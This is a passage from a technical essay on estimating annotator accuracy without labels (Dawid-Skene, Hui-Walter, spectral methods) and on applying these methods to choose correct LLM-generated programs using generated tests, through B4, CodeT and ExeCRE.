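If the model is right, the majority estimates make all three readers look too good. The standard errors are large despite the 1,692 X-rays, because only about 92 men had the condition and only those men provide information about missed cases. The model has seven unknowns and the data have seven free shares, so the model reproduces the data exactly and the data can't be used to test it. Walter and Irwig point out that the results are equally consistent with readers 1 and 3 making correlated errors.

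### Two annotators and two populations

*Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) shows how to estimate accuracy with only two annotators, in this case diagnostic tests. Both tests are applied in two populations with different prevalences. Each population provides three independent proportions of results, making six in total. If each test has the same sensitivity and specificity in both populations, there are also six unknowns: two sensitivities, two specificities and two prevalences.

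Their example compares two skin tests for tuberculosis, the established Mantoux test and the newer Tine test. It uses results from 555 people in a school district in the southern United States, where the estimated prevalence was 2.7%, and 1,322 people at a sanatorium in Missouri, where it was 71.7%. Because very few people in the school district had tuberculosis, disagreements between the tests there were almost always false positives. At the sanatorium, most disagreements were cases that one test had missed. Using both sets of results makes it possible to estimate the two kinds of error separately.

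Hui and Walter estimated that the Mantoux test missed 3.4% of cases and the Tine test 3.1%. These estimates agree well with the results for 362 patients whose tuberculosis was confirmed by laboratory culture, among whom the Mantoux test missed 3.0% and the Tine test 3.3%. However, those patients came from the same sanatorium study, and they can't be used to check the false alarm rates.

The method rests on three assumptions, and each can fail:

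- The prevalences must differ. If they are equal, the second table only repeats the first, and infinitely many solutions fit. *Sensitivity and specificity of human point-of-care circulating cathodic antigen (POC-CCA) test*, a study of a parasitic disease in African livestock, planned to treat live animals and animals at abattoirs as two populations. Their observed prevalences turned out to be similar, so the researchers merged them and relied on prior information about the tests instead.
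- Each test must be equally accurate in both populations. *Evaluating Diagnostic Tests With Near-Perfect Specificity* considers a test for tuberculosis in vaccinated and unvaccinated cattle. If its accuracy differs between the two, a single shared estimate will be too high for one group and too low for the other.
- The tests must err independently. Hui and Walter consider this reasonable for tests that work in unrelated ways, such as an X-ray and a blood test. Their own example is less convincing, because both tests look for a reaction on the skin of the arm.

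### Label swapping

The three-way formula gives d², so d could be positive or negative. For example, accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 produce the same agreement rates as accuracies of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. In the general model, *label swapping* exchanges the two classes, along with each annotator's error rates for them, and leaves the probability of the data unchanged.

In the swapped solution for the asbestos workers, 94.6% of the men have thickened linings, and reader 1 detects only 1.1% of those cases while wrongly reporting the condition in 76.5% of healthy men. Additional X-rays, however many, would not rule this out. We know it is absurd only because we expect radiologists to do better than chance.

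Choosing between the two solutions therefore requires an extra assumption. Hui and Walter assume only that the established test is better than chance. Jaffe and colleagues assume that more than half of the annotators are better than chance, and Bonald and Combes assume that the average d is positive.

These versions can give different answers. Suppose one annotator is right 95% of the time and two are right 45% of the time, so the d values are 0.9, −0.1 and −0.1. Their average is positive, so the averaging rule gives the correct solution. The rule that most annotators beat chance gives the swapped solution, in which the best annotator is right only 5% of the time.

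### The general result

The mathematics comes from a theorem that Kruskal proved in *Three-way arrays* (1977). *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables* (Allman, Matias and Rhodes, 2009) applies it to models of the Dawid-Skene type. A *view* is one annotator or a group of annotators treated as one. If three independent views of each item distinguish the classes well enough, they determine the prevalences and all the confusion matrices, apart from the names of the classes.

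The theorem uses a table of answer probabilities for each view, with one row per class. A view's score is the largest number k for which every set of k rows is linearly independent, meaning that no row in the set is a weighted sum of the others. With r classes, the three scores must add up to at least 2r + 2, which is six for two classes. In that case, a view scores two if its answer probabilities differ between the classes and one if they don't, so all three views must be informative. Bonald and Combes show that if only two annotators are informative, the labels determine only the product of their d values.

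Grouping annotators makes the theorem useful for larger problems. Two yes/no annotators treated as one view have four possible joint answers, so they can distinguish up to four classes. Five yes/no annotators, grouped as two, two and one, are generally enough for four classes because their scores add up to 4 + 4 + 2 = 10.

Counting unknowns can't safely replace the theorem. Allman and colleagues describe an example by the statistician Goodman with three classes and four yes/no annotators. It has 14 unknowns and 15 free shares, yet infinitely many sets of parameters fit the same data.

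Their own result is that the parameters are *generically* identifiable, which means that the exceptions, such as an annotator who guesses at random, form a set of measure zero, so randomly chosen parameters would almost never be among them. However, parameters close to an exception are still hard to estimate. The theorem covers Boyd and Cruz because they are not guessing, but they are close enough to it that estimating Ames's accuracy from their answers takes thousands of X-rays.

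### Estimators that avoid local maxima

Identifiability means that, with unlimited data, only the right answer fits, up to label swapping. EM can still stop at a local maximum. Spectral methods avoid this by calculating the estimates from the covariances, with no starting guess.

Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013), in *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data*, arrange the covariances of all pairs of annotators in a square table. Each entry off the diagonal is d_i × d_j times a constant. The diagonal entries do not follow this pattern, so the method first replaces them with estimates of what they would be if they did. The table's leading eigenvector then estimates the d values up to a common factor, and sorting its entries ranks the annotators. The error in the eigenvector shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so with enough items the ranking is correct, provided most annotators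 are better than chance.

In their simulations, 100 independent classifiers labelled 600 items, and some of the classifiers were worse than chance. The classifier with the largest eigenvector entry was the best at least 80% of the time, and the best classifier had one of the five largest entries more than 99% of the time.

Parisi and colleagues also use the eigenvector entries as voting weights. This is accurate when all annotators are close to chance, but it gives too little weight to one who is much better than the rest. Suppose Ames, who is right 90% of the time, disagrees with five doctors who are each right 60% of the time. Ames's d is 0.8 and the other five doctors' d values add up to 1.0, so Ames loses the vote. With the correct logarithmic weights, Ames has 2.20 and the others have a total of 2.03, so Ames wins. Running EM from the spectral labels can correct this. On 17 real datasets,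 EM did at least as well starting from the spectral labels as it did starting from majority voting.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Spectral Methods meet EM*, extend the approach to any number of classes. They divide the annotators into three groups and average the labels within each group to get three views. The two-way and three-way averages of these views determine each group's confusion matrix. From the group matrices, they calculate a confusion matrix for each annotator and use these as the starting point for EM.

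They prove that with enough annotators and items, a single round of EM from this starting point labels every item correctly with high probability and estimates the confusion matrices at close to the best possible rate. The proof assumes that the groups can distinguish the classes, that in each group the correct label is on average more likely than any particular wrong one, and that no annotator has an error rate of exactly zero. The number of items required grows with the thirteenth power of 1/σ, where σ measures how well the groups separate the classes. Halving σ multiplies that number by about 8,000, though they acknowledge that the requirement could probably be lowered.

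The guarantee of correct labels also requires many annotators, however many items there are. With unlimited items, we could learn that three annotators are right exactly 90%, 80% and 70% of the time. But if the classes are equally common, the best possible labels would still be wrong for about one item in ten, because three answers are not enough evidence about each item.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on five sets of crowd labels with known correct answers. The table shows the percentage of items each method mislabelled.

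| Task | EM from the spectral start | EM from majority voting | Majority voting alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird species | 10.1 | 11.1 | 24.1 |
| Whether one text implies another | 7.1 | 7.1 | 10.3 |
| Document quality | 29.8 | 30.0 | 34.9 |
| Dog breeds | 16.9 | 16.7 | 19.6 |
| Relevance of search results | 15.9 | 15.7 | 26.9 |

Estimating the annotators' reliability clearly improved on majority voting, but the choice of starting point made almost no difference, so local maxima were probably not the main source of error in these datasets. Proofs about the model apply only to data that satisfy its assumptions, and the 30% error rate on document quality suggests that those data did not.

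### The conditions

For two classes, agreement determines accuracy when four conditions hold. The labels themselves can confirm only some of them.

1. There are at least three informative views, or two in populations with different prevalences. Counting annotators can overstate the number of views, because an annotator who copies another adds nothing.
2. The annotators' errors are conditionally independent. Three yes/no annotators leave no spare information to test this. Four leave six free shares, which is enough for a goodness-of-fit test, but Walter and Irwig warn that the test may often miss a real violation.
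3. The annotators are better than chance on average. The labels can never confirm this, since the swapped solution fits them equally well.
4. There are enough items. The standard errors show how many, but they are themselves correct only if the errors are independent.

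## How solutions and tests fit the model

To apply these conditions to code, we have to choose what counts as an item and an annotator. The four natural choices below are for problems with N solutions and M tests.

| Items | Annotators | Latent labels | Unknown parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs, one from each of many problems | The coder and the tester | The correct output | At least 2, with one observed rate |
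| Solutions to one problem | Its M tests | Whether each solution is correct | 2M + 1 |
| Inputs to one problem | Its N solutions | Whether the most common output is right | 2N + 1 |
| Solutions and tests to one problem | Each side labels the other | Whether each solution and each test is correct | 4 |

### The coder and the tester as two annotators

Suppose a language model writes one program and one test for each of 1,000 problems. Each test contains an input and an expected output, and the program computes its own output for that input. The coder and the tester have therefore answered the same question, and they agree when the program passes the test. Say this happens on 600 problems.

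An output of 17 for one problem is unrelated to an output of 17 for another, so we cannot build a confusion matrix across problems. The only usable observation is the pass rate of 0.6. If the errors are independent and two wrong outputs never match, this rate is the coder's accuracy multiplied by the tester's. The coder could be right 75% of the time and the tester 80%, or the coder could be right 100% of the time and the tester 60%. If wrong outputs sometimes match, how often they match is a third unknown.

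Hui and Walter's two-population method does not help here either. If we sort the problems into easy and hard ones, the coder's and tester's accuracies both differ between the groups, so each group adds one pass rate and two new unknowns.

An independent third source of answers would make the accuracies identifiable. An easier option is to sample many solutions and tests for each problem, which produces a matrix showing which solutions pass which tests.

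### Each test as an annotator of solutions

The most direct way to apply the Dawid-Skene model to a pass matrix is to treat each solution as an item and each test as an annotator. A test's sensitivity is its pass rate among correct solutions, and its specificity is its failure rate among incorrect ones. The quantity d, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is then the test's pass rate among correct solutions minus its pass rate among incorrect ones. Sun and colleagues call this the test's *discriminative power*.

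Treating solutions as items and tests as annotators lets the model estimate which solutions are correct and how useful each test is. However, with 200 solutions and 500 tests, the model has to estimate 1,001 parameters from only 200 items: the sensitivity and specificity of each test, plus the share of solutions that are correct. If 20 of the solutions are correct, the estimate of each test's sensitivity depends on those 20.

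Conditional independence is also doubtful. For example, two tests that use an empty list as input will both fail any incorrect program that crashes on an empty list.

### Each solution as an annotator of inputs

We can also swap the roles, treating the programs as annotators and the inputs as the items they label. The latent label is then the correct output for an input, and each program's answer is the output it produces. Dong and colleagues use the Dawid-Skene model this way, with about ten programs and 300 inputs per problem. They first reduce each output to whether it matches the most common one, which leaves 21 parameters.

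Random inputs need no expected outputs, so no test can be wrong. They are also easy to generate, so the number of items can grow without asking the language model for more programs. The result is an estimate of how often each program gives the right output, but a program that fails only on empty lists could be right on 99% of random inputs and still be an incorrect solution.

### B4: solutions and tests both uncertain

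In *B4*, Chen and colleagues treat the correctness of every solution and every test as a latent label. Four probabilities then describe the whole pass matrix. A solution is correct with probability p_s and a test with probability p_u. The other two, θ₁ and θ₀, give the chance that an incorrect solution passes a test:

| Probability of passing | Correct test | Wrong test |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solution | 1 | 0 |
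| Incorrect solution | θ₁ | θ₀ |

The model makes three assumptions:

- All correct solutions behave identically. They therefore pass exactly the same tests, and those tests are the correct ones.
- The correctness of solutions is independent of the correctness of tests.
- Whether an incorrect solution passes a test depends only on whether that test is correct.

Let a *reading* be any guess about which solutions and tests are correct. Bayes' rule gives

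P(reading | pass matrix) ∝ P(pass matrix | reading) × P(reading).

If a reading treats two solutions as correct although they pass different tests, its probability is zero. In a possible reading, the rows of the correct solutions have probability one, because the model leaves nothing in them to chance. Only the incorrect solutions matter. Suppose they pass k₁ of their m₁ runs on correct tests and k₀ of their m₀ runs on wrong tests. Then

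P(pass matrix | reading) = θ₁^k₁ (1 − θ₁)^(m₁ − k₁) × θ₀^k₀ (1 − θ₀)^(m₀ − k₀).

If the reading has n_s correct solutions out of N and n_u correct tests out of M, its own probability is

P(reading) = p_s^n_s (1 − p_s)^(N − n_s) × p_u^n_u (1 − p_u)^(M − n_u).

The four probabilities are unknown, so B4 averages over their plausible values. It gives each one a *Beta distribution*, a standard prior for a quantity between 0 and 1. The average of each factor is then a Beta function, which for whole numbers is B(a, b) = (a − 1)! (b − 1)! / (a + b − 1)!. The name B4 refers to the four Beta functions in the score:

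B(k₁ + 1, m₁ − k₁ + 1) × B(k₀ + 1, m₀ − k₀ + β₀) × B(n_s + α, N − n_s + 1) × B(n_u + α, M − n_u + 1).

The user sets α and β₀. A large α gives more weight to readings with many correct solutions and tests, and a large β₀ expresses the belief that θ₀ is close to zero. The prior for θ₁ is flat. Chen and colleagues prove that the error in B4's probabilities is bounded by how far these priors are from the true distributions of the four quantities.

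There are 2^(N + M) ways to mark solutions and tests as correct, but B4 scores very few of them. It groups the solutions that pass exactly the same tests and accepts or rejects each group as a whole. The number of ways it scores then equals the number of different rows in the pass matrix.

### The small example worked through

In the earlier example with four solutions and five tests, there are 512 ways to mark them, but only three different rows, because solutions 1 and 2 pass the same tests. With α and β₀ both set to 10, the scores are:

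| Solutions taken as correct | Tests taken as correct | Other solutions passing correct tests | Other solutions passing wrong tests | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1, 2, 3 | 3 of 6 | 3 of 4 | 1.20 × 10⁻¹² |
| 3 | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 6 of 12 | 2 of 3 | 1.15 × 10⁻¹³ |
| 4 | 3, 4 | 4 of 6 | 6 of 9 | 1.24 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

The score for the reading in the top row is the product of four Beta functions: B(4, 4) = 1/140, B(4, 11) = 1/4,004, B(12, 3) = 1/1,092 and B(13, 3) = 1/1,365. Dividing this score by the sum of the three scores gives the reading a probability of 91%, so B4 selects solutions 1 and 2, which are correct.

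The main reason is that two solutions have the same row. If both are correct, the model fully explains ten of the 20 entries and leaves the rest to chance. Each of the other readings explains only five and requires two incorrect programs to have given identical results on all five tests by chance.

Exact inference would also include the cases where only one of solutions 1 and 2 is correct. Cai compares this kind of inference with B4's rule of judging whole groups. Exact inference changes little here. The probability that solution 1 is correct becomes 89%, still far above solution 3's 8%.

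### How often wrong programs pass wrong tests

The prior for θ₀ is based on how likely an incorrect program is to pass a wrong test. To pass, the program has to produce the same wrong output that the test expects, which is unlikely to happen by chance if there are many possible outputs. An incorrect program passes a correct test whenever the test misses its bug, which can happen often.

Chen and colleagues checked the argument on the 164 hand-written Python problems in HumanEval. They generated solutions and tests with five language models and used reference solutions to measure θ₀ and θ₁ for each problem. Most values of θ₀ were close to zero, while θ₁ was spread fairly evenly between 0 and 1.

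The argument is weaker when few outputs are possible. If a function returns only true or false, a wrong test expects the opposite of the right answer, so every program that gets that input wrong passes the test. If incorrect programs fail equally often on the inputs used in correct tests and in wrong ones, θ₀ equals 1 − θ₁. An incorrect program that passes 60% of correct tests would then pass 40% of wrong ones.

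A shared misreading of the problem also raises θ₀, because the tests then describe what the incorrect programs do. β₀ should therefore be smaller when shared misreadings are more common, since the prior's expected value for θ₀ is 1/(1 + β₀), which is about 0.09 when β₀ is 10 and 0.0001 when β₀ is 10,000. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that shared misreadings raise θ₀, but mistakenly suggest that a higher θ₀ would call for a larger β₀.

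In the correct reading of the small example, incorrect solutions pass wrong tests in three runs out of four, so a prior that makes such passes nearly impossible counts against that reading. With α at 10, solution 3 has the highest score once β₀ exceeds about 141. On real problems, Chen and colleagues set α to 1,000 and use values of β₀ from 10⁴ to 10⁶. At a β₀ of 10⁴, the score for solution 3 is about 58 times the score for solutions 1 and 2. The example's correct answer therefore depends on a β₀ far below the values that did best in practice. The same settings may still work on larger matrices, because the example has only five tests, too few to outweigh such a strong prior.

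Those large values of β₀ are also hard to defend as beliefs about θ₀. Chen and colleagues measured a θ₀ of about 0.1 for solutions and tests from CodeGen, one of the five language models, and used that value in their simulations. A β₀ of 10⁵ implies an expected θ₀ of one in 100,000. In practice, β₀ seems to act as an adjustable penalty on interpretations of the pass matrix in which rejected solutions pass rejected tests. Its best value depends on the language model and the problems, and can't be determined from the pass matrix.

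### When counting passed tests works

B4's table of four probabilities describes two kinds of Dawid-Skene annotator. A correct test passes every correct solution and a share θ₁ of the incorrect ones, so its discriminative power is 1 − θ₁. A wrong test passes no correct solution and a share θ₀ of the incorrect ones, so its discriminative power is −θ₀. A wrong test is therefore never better than chance in this model, and when θ₀ is zero it doesn't help identify the correct solutions.

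If a share p_u of the tests is correct, the average discriminative power is

μ = p_u (1 − θ₁) − (1 − p_u) θ₀.

The sign of this average decides whether counting passed tests works. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning*, prove this as the basis for CURE, a method that trains one language model in both roles. Their proof compares a correct solution with an incorrect one, test by test:

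1. If the test is correct and the incorrect solution fails it, the correct solution gains a one-point lead. This has probability p_u (1 − θ₁).
2. If the test is wrong and the incorrect solution passes it, the correct solution loses a point. This has probability (1 − p_u) θ₀.
3. In all other cases both solutions pass or both fail, and the lead does not change.

The lead changes by μ per test on average, so by the law of large numbers it is close to μm after m tests when m is large. As m grows, the probability that the correct solution is ahead approaches one if μ is positive, one half if μ is zero, and zero if μ is negative, in which case adding tests makes the choice worse.

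In the CodeGen data, about 30% of the tests were correct, θ₁ was about 0.4 and θ₀ about 0.1. This gives μ = 0.3 × 0.6 − 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.11, so counting can work even though most of the tests are wrong. With the same error rates, counting would work as long as more than 14% of the tests were correct. But if a shared misreading raised θ₀ to 0.5, μ would be −0.17.

For functions that return true or false, substituting θ₀ = 1 − θ₁ gives μ = (2p_u − 1)(1 − θ₁), which is positive only if more than half of the tests are correct. Wang and colleagues list true-or-false problems, ambiguous descriptions and inaccurate tests among the cases where counting can fail.

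They also prove that the correct solution is ahead with probability at least roughly 1 − e^(−μ²m/8). This bound is loose. When μ is 0.11, it requires about 2,000 tests to guarantee a 95% probability, while a normal approximation suggests about 60 are enough.

An average can also hide an incorrect solution that does well. In the small example, p_u is 0.6, θ₁ is 0.5 and θ₀ is 0.75, so μ is zero. Correct solutions pass three tests and incorrect ones pass three on average, but the two incorrect solutions differ: solution 3 passes four tests and solution 4 passes two. Counting selects solution 3 because it passes the most tests. For counting to select a correct solution, that solution has to pass more tests than every incorrect one, not just more than their average.

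The Dawid-Skene model rules out label swapping partly by assuming that the average d is positive. B4 can find the right answer without that assumption because its two classes are not interchangeable. Correct solutions all have the same row, while incorrect ones vary at random. B4 therefore replaces the assumption that tests are better than chance on average with the assumption that incorrect solutions rarely behave alike.

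### MaxPass and CodeT

Chen and colleagues compare B4 with two simpler selectors. *MaxPass*, the majority vote described earlier, chooses the solution that passes the most tests. *CodeT*, which a different team proposed in 2022, groups solutions that pass exactly the same tests. It multiplies the number of solutions in each group by the number of tests they pass, then chooses from the group with the highest product.

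In the small example, the products are 2 × 3 = 6 for solutions 1 and 2, 1 × 4 = 4 for solution 3 and 1 × 2 = 2 for solution 4, so CodeT chooses correctly. In their CodeT experiments, Chen and colleagues used the square root of the number of solutions, because they considered passing more tests more important than having more matching solutions. This lowers the winning score to 4.24, just above the 4 for solution 3.

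CodeT assumes that solutions and tests are independent samples from the language model, and that two incorrect solutions rarely pass the same set of tests by chance. B4 builds the same ideas into a probability model and uses it to work out when each simpler rule fails.

MaxPass works if there are enough correct tests, but it gets worse as the number of incorrect solutions grows. Suppose nine of 30 tests are correct and the error rates are those from the CodeGen data. An incorrect solution then has an 8.6% chance of passing at least nine tests, which would match or beat a correct one. The chance that at least one incorrect solution does this is 51% if there are eight of them and above 99.9% if there are 100. With 300 tests, 90 of them correct, the risk would be almost zero even with 100 incorrect solutions.

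CodeT's accuracy depends on the share of correct solutions. For a given set of tests, let θ′ be the probability that a random solution is incorrect and passes one particular set of n′ tests. Each added solution increases the product for that incorrect group by θ′n′ on average, and the product for the correct group by p_s n_u. As the number of solutions grows, CodeT's accuracy against the incorrect group therefore approaches one if p_s n_u is larger and zero if θ′n′ is larger. In the first case more solutions make CodeT better, whereas they always make MaxPass worse.

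If errors were independent, CodeT would almost never fail when given many solutions. With the same 30 tests, even the strongest incorrect group would win in the long run only if fewer than about one solution in 9,000 were correct. Incorrect groups become large in practice because the incorrect programs make the same mistake.

One HumanEval problem asks for a list sorted in an order that depends on "sum( first index value, last index value)". This means the sum of the first and last numbers, but some programs added up the whole list. CodeT's top group contained four of these incorrect programs, which passed 138 tests. The correct group had three programs, which passed 158, so MaxPass would have ranked it higher. If errors were independent, four incorrect programs would almost never give identical results on hundreds of tests.

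In another HumanEval problem, a program has to check whether all numbers in a list are below a threshold. A group of 30 incorrect programs, which mishandled numbers equal to the threshold, passed 226 tests, while the 61 correct programs passed 218. CodeT selected the correct programs because their group was larger, while MaxPass would have selected the incorrect ones.

Using both counts also worked better on average. The table gives the percentage of HumanEval problems solved by a single chosen solution, for an older and a newer version of Codex.

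| | Random choice | Tests passed only | Group size only | CodeT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex (cushman-001) | 33.5 | 29.9 | 41.2 | 44.5 |
| Codex (davinci-002) | 47.0 | 58.4 | 55.9 | 65.8 |

For the older version, ranking solutions by tests passed was worse than choosing at random. The newer version wrote more accurate tests, and the same ranking gained more than 11 points.

### B4 against the simpler rules

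In simulations with ten solutions and 30 tests, B4 was more accurate than both simpler rules at every setting tried. But the simulated data followed B4's assumptions, so the results are weak evidence of how it performs on real programs.

Chen and colleagues also tested B4 on real output from five language models. Besides HumanEval, they used MBPP, a set of 427 short Python problems, and APPS, which has 5,000 problems from coding websites at three levels of difficulty. They left out problems for which all or none of the solutions were correct, since no selector could make a difference there. These are some of the results, again as percentages solved, with β₀ at 10⁵:

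| Problems and language model | Random choice | MaxPass | CodeT | B4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, CodeGen | 32.5 | 28.6 | 51.5 | 58.0 |
| HumanEval, Codex | 39.2 | 57.8 | 71.7 | 73.1 |
| HumanEval, Deepseek-Coder | 65.3 | 58.2 | 79.2 | 78.5 |
| MBPP, Codex | 55.1 | 70.5 | 80.0 | 81.3 |
| APPS competition level, Codex | 7.9 | 16.8 | 17.3 | 25.2 |

B4's average relative improvement over CodeT was between 6.1% and 7.5%, depending on β₀. On problems for which fewer than half of the solutions were correct, it was between 10.1% and 12.0%. The largest gain was on the competition-level problems in this harder group, where B4 raised the share solved from 16.0% to 24.0%.

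For Deepseek-Coder on HumanEval, CodeT did slightly better than B4 at two of the three values of β₀. All three values also lie in the range that worked best on these problems, so the averages may be somewhat too high for new problems. B4's gains are still fairly consistent across language models, and they are largest where the theory predicts that CodeT will do poorly.

### Differences from crowd work

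A crowd worker may label thousands of items, and what we learn about the worker on one item helps with the next. But a test applies to only one problem, so its estimated error rates are of no further use once we have selected a solution.

B4 handles this by assuming that all correct tests for a problem share one θ₁ and all wrong ones share one θ₀, so it averages over only four probabilities, however many tests there are. The drawback is that a correct test with an ordinary input gets the same θ₁ as one that catches a rare bug. B4 shares information between problems only through its priors, and setting them well may require some verified answers. Fan and colleagues, for example, adjust the priors using ten labelled problems.

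The other difference is that two patients with identical records are still two patients, but when a language model writes the same program twice, the second copy passes and fails exactly the same tests and provides no new information about the tests. The repetition does show that the language model tends to write that program, which is evidence of correctness only if correct programs recur more often than incorrect ones.

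B4 and CodeT both count copies as separate evidence, so copies can change which solution they select. If solution 2 in the small example is a copy of solution 1 and we remove it, B4 with α and β₀ at 10 scores solution 3 higher by a factor of 44. If we instead keep all four solutions and add one copy of solution 3, the factor is 38. CodeT also switches to solution 3 in both cases.

Copied tests have a similar effect. A test that appears ten times counts as ten votes in MaxPass and adds ten to the count of passed tests in CodeT.

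In an experiment with the older version of Codex, Chen and colleagues removed duplicates from CodeT's data. On HumanEval, removing duplicate solutions raised the share of problems solved from 44.5% to 46.9%, while removing duplicate tests lowered it to 42.2%. On MBPP, every kind of removal lowered the score slightly. Their procedure only treated programs as duplicates if their text was identical after standard formatting, so differently written programs with the same bug still counted separately.

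Trivial programs, which return their input unchanged or give the same answer to everything, are an extreme case of this. Codex often wrote them on hard problems, and they made up about 9.2% of solutions in one set of competition problems. A rule that groups programs by their outputs and ignores the tests can wrongly treat a group of trivial programs as a consensus. Trivial programs rarely pass the generated tests, so CodeT gives them a low score, and removing them made little difference to its results. This protection fails when the tests contain the same mistake as the programs.

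## The case that the inference transfers

The argument for transfer is that programs suit the method better than doctors do. If a problem has one right output for each input, all correct programs agree on every input. Wrong programs can fail in many ways, so they tend to disagree with each other. *Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in LLM Code Generation with Functional Clustering* (Ravuri and Amarasinghe, 2025) describes correct programs as falling into one group, even when their text differs greatly, and mistakes as "essentially random" and scattered over many small groups.

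This would make agreement strong evidence of correctness even when most programs are wrong. Suppose 30% of a language model's programs for a problem are correct and the other 70% are divided evenly among 20 different bugs (3.5% each). Two random programs are both correct 9% of the time and share a bug 2.45% of the time. If they behave identically, the probability that both are correct is 0.09/0.1145, or 79%. For two doctors who are each right 30% of the time on a yes/no question, the same calculation gives 16%, because there is only one way to be wrong. The argument depends on the mistakes being spread across many bugs. If half of the wrong programs had the same bug, the 79% would drop to about 40%.

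Running a program also gives firmer evidence than asking for an opinion. A doctor who reads the same X-ray twice may give two different answers, but a program normally gives the same output every time it gets the same input. If two programs give different outputs for an input with one right answer, at least one must be wrong. Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation*, contrast this with methods that compare the wording of answers or ask a language model to compare them. Those methods have no definite truth to check against.

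Running the programs on many inputs also exposes most differences between them. If two programs differ on 2% of inputs, the probability that none of 300 random inputs reveals the difference is 0.98³⁰⁰, or 0.2%. If they differ on 0.1%, the probability is 74%, so a rare bug can still go unnoticed.

A test's expected output is usually harder to get right than its input. Lee, Yoon and colleagues (*Confidence-Gated Transductive Test Generation for Code Reranking*, 2026) use extra computation to predict the output only when a method that needs less of it has low confidence. Ravuri and Amarasinghe avoid the problem by asking the language model for inputs alone and comparing what the programs do with them. Other methods keep the expected outputs and use solutions and tests to check each other. *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) does this with the rule that Chen and colleagues introduced in CodeT,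 then labels each generated test as valid or invalid.

### ExeCRE

Dong and colleagues developed ExeCRE for self-correction, in which a language model tests its own solution and revises it if a test fails. A test with a wrong expected output can lead the model to break a correct solution. ExeCRE tries to prevent this by taking expected outputs only from a program that the Dawid-Skene model rates as reliable. It works as follows:

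1. The language model writes ten reference programs that use brute force, for example by trying every possibility. Such programs are slow, but language models get them right more often than fast ones.
2. The language model describes the format of valid inputs, including the range of each value. Ordinary code then generates 300 random inputs from this description, with at most 20 elements in each list so that the slow programs can finish.
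3. Every program runs on every input. An output becomes a 1 if it matches the most common output for that input and a 0 if it does not. Crashes and timeouts count as missing labels.
4. EM estimates π, the share of inputs on which the most common output is right. It also estimates how often each program gives a 1 when that output is right and a 0 when it is wrong.
5. Each program's reliability score is π × P(1 | most common output right) + (1 − π) × P(0 | most common output wrong).
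6. If the highest score is at least 0.95, that program supplies the expected outputs for new tests. Otherwise ExeCRE falls back on the public tests that come with the problem.

Step 3 makes the estimation possible, because the raw outputs can take more distinct values than there are inputs, far too many for a confusion matrix. But it discards information. Suppose four programs output 17, three output the correct answer, 19, and the other three each output a different wrong answer. The six programs that didn't output 17 all get a 0, so the model treats them as if they agreed, even though only three of them gave the same answer.

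Label swapping is still possible, and here it would turn every score s into 1 − s. Starting EM from the vote shares favours the solution in which the most common output is usually right.

### Results on LiveCodeBench

Dong and colleagues tested ExeCRE on 182 programming-contest problems from LiveCodeBench, published between January and May 2025. They first measured how well it decides whether to adopt a reference program. Precision is the share of adopted programs that are correct. Recall is the share of correct candidates that the method adopts, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. A program that is correct but too slow counts as correct here. These are the results with DeepSeek-V3.2, in percent:

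| How the method judges the reference program | F1 | Precision | Recall | Problems with fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The language model's opinion | 60.5 | 94.2 | 44.6 | 71.4 |
| A small model trained to judge code | 72.6 | 83.0 | 64.6 | 50.3 |
| Voting on outputs | 70.8 | 87.2 | 59.7 | 55.4 |
| Dawid-Skene on outputs | 76.6 | 86.5 | 68.8 | 48.6 |

Compared with voting, the Dawid-Skene version has about the same precision and higher recall. It adopted a reference program on about 94 of the 182 problems, and about 81 of those programs were correct. Voting adopted about 81 programs, of which about 71 were correct. The Dawid-Skene version therefore adopted roughly ten more correct programs and about two more wrong ones.

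Part of this gain may come from the threshold. Both methods required a score of 0.95, but the scores measure different things. The voting score is the average share of programs that give the same output, so if one of the ten programs is always wrong, even a perfect program can't score above 0.9. The Dawid-Skene score has no such limit. Dong and colleagues lowered the threshold for the small trained judge so that it would fall back about as often as ExeCRE, but they kept voting at 0.95. Lowering the voting threshold too would have made the comparison fairer.

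The largest effect was on misleading feedback, which tells the language model that a correct solution is wrong. With GPT-5.2, this happened on an average of 113.2 of the 182 problems under TextGrad, in which the model criticizes its own work, and on 14.0 under ExeCRE. In the end, ExeCRE solved 72.8% of the problems, compared with 69.9% for TextGrad and 62.7% for a single attempt without correction. GPT-5.2's training data extend past the dates of these problems and may include some of them, but this applies to every method in the comparison.

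The drop from 113.2 to 14.0 is good evidence for relying on execution instead of opinion. It is weaker evidence for the Dawid-Skene model, because the comparison does not include a version of ExeCRE that uses voting in its place. TextGrad also has no rule for withholding feedback when the evidence is weak, whereas ExeCRE fell back on the public tests for about half of the problems in the DeepSeek experiment.

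The method does not seem to depend much on how the inputs are made. On 65 of the problems, Dong and colleagues replaced their random inputs with inputs from a fuzzing tool and with inputs written by a language model. F1 stayed between 0.79 and 0.81, although precision fell from 0.87 to about 0.80. They also found no clear sign that agreement among wrong programs led ExeCRE to adopt more of them, but acknowledge that it can still adopt one when many candidates share a bug.

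### The coupon example

Dong and colleagues use a small example to show how the Dawid-Skene model can correct a vote. A coupon is valid if the subtotal is at least 25 and the order has at least three items. Programs A, B and C apply this rule correctly. D and E require a subtotal above 25, and F and G require more than three items. The coupon is valid for all three of these inputs:

| Input | A, B, C | D, E | F, G | Most common answer |
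|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtotal 25, 5 items | valid | invalid | valid | valid |
| Subtotal 40, 3 items | valid | valid | invalid | valid |
| Subtotal 25, 3 items | valid | invalid | invalid | invalid |

On the third input, both bugs appear and the four wrong programs outvote the three correct ones. The correct programs, A, B and C, each have an average voting score of 13/21, or 0.62, over the three inputs, and the other four each have 11/21, or 0.52. The correct programs score slightly higher, but still far below 0.95, so the voting version falls back.

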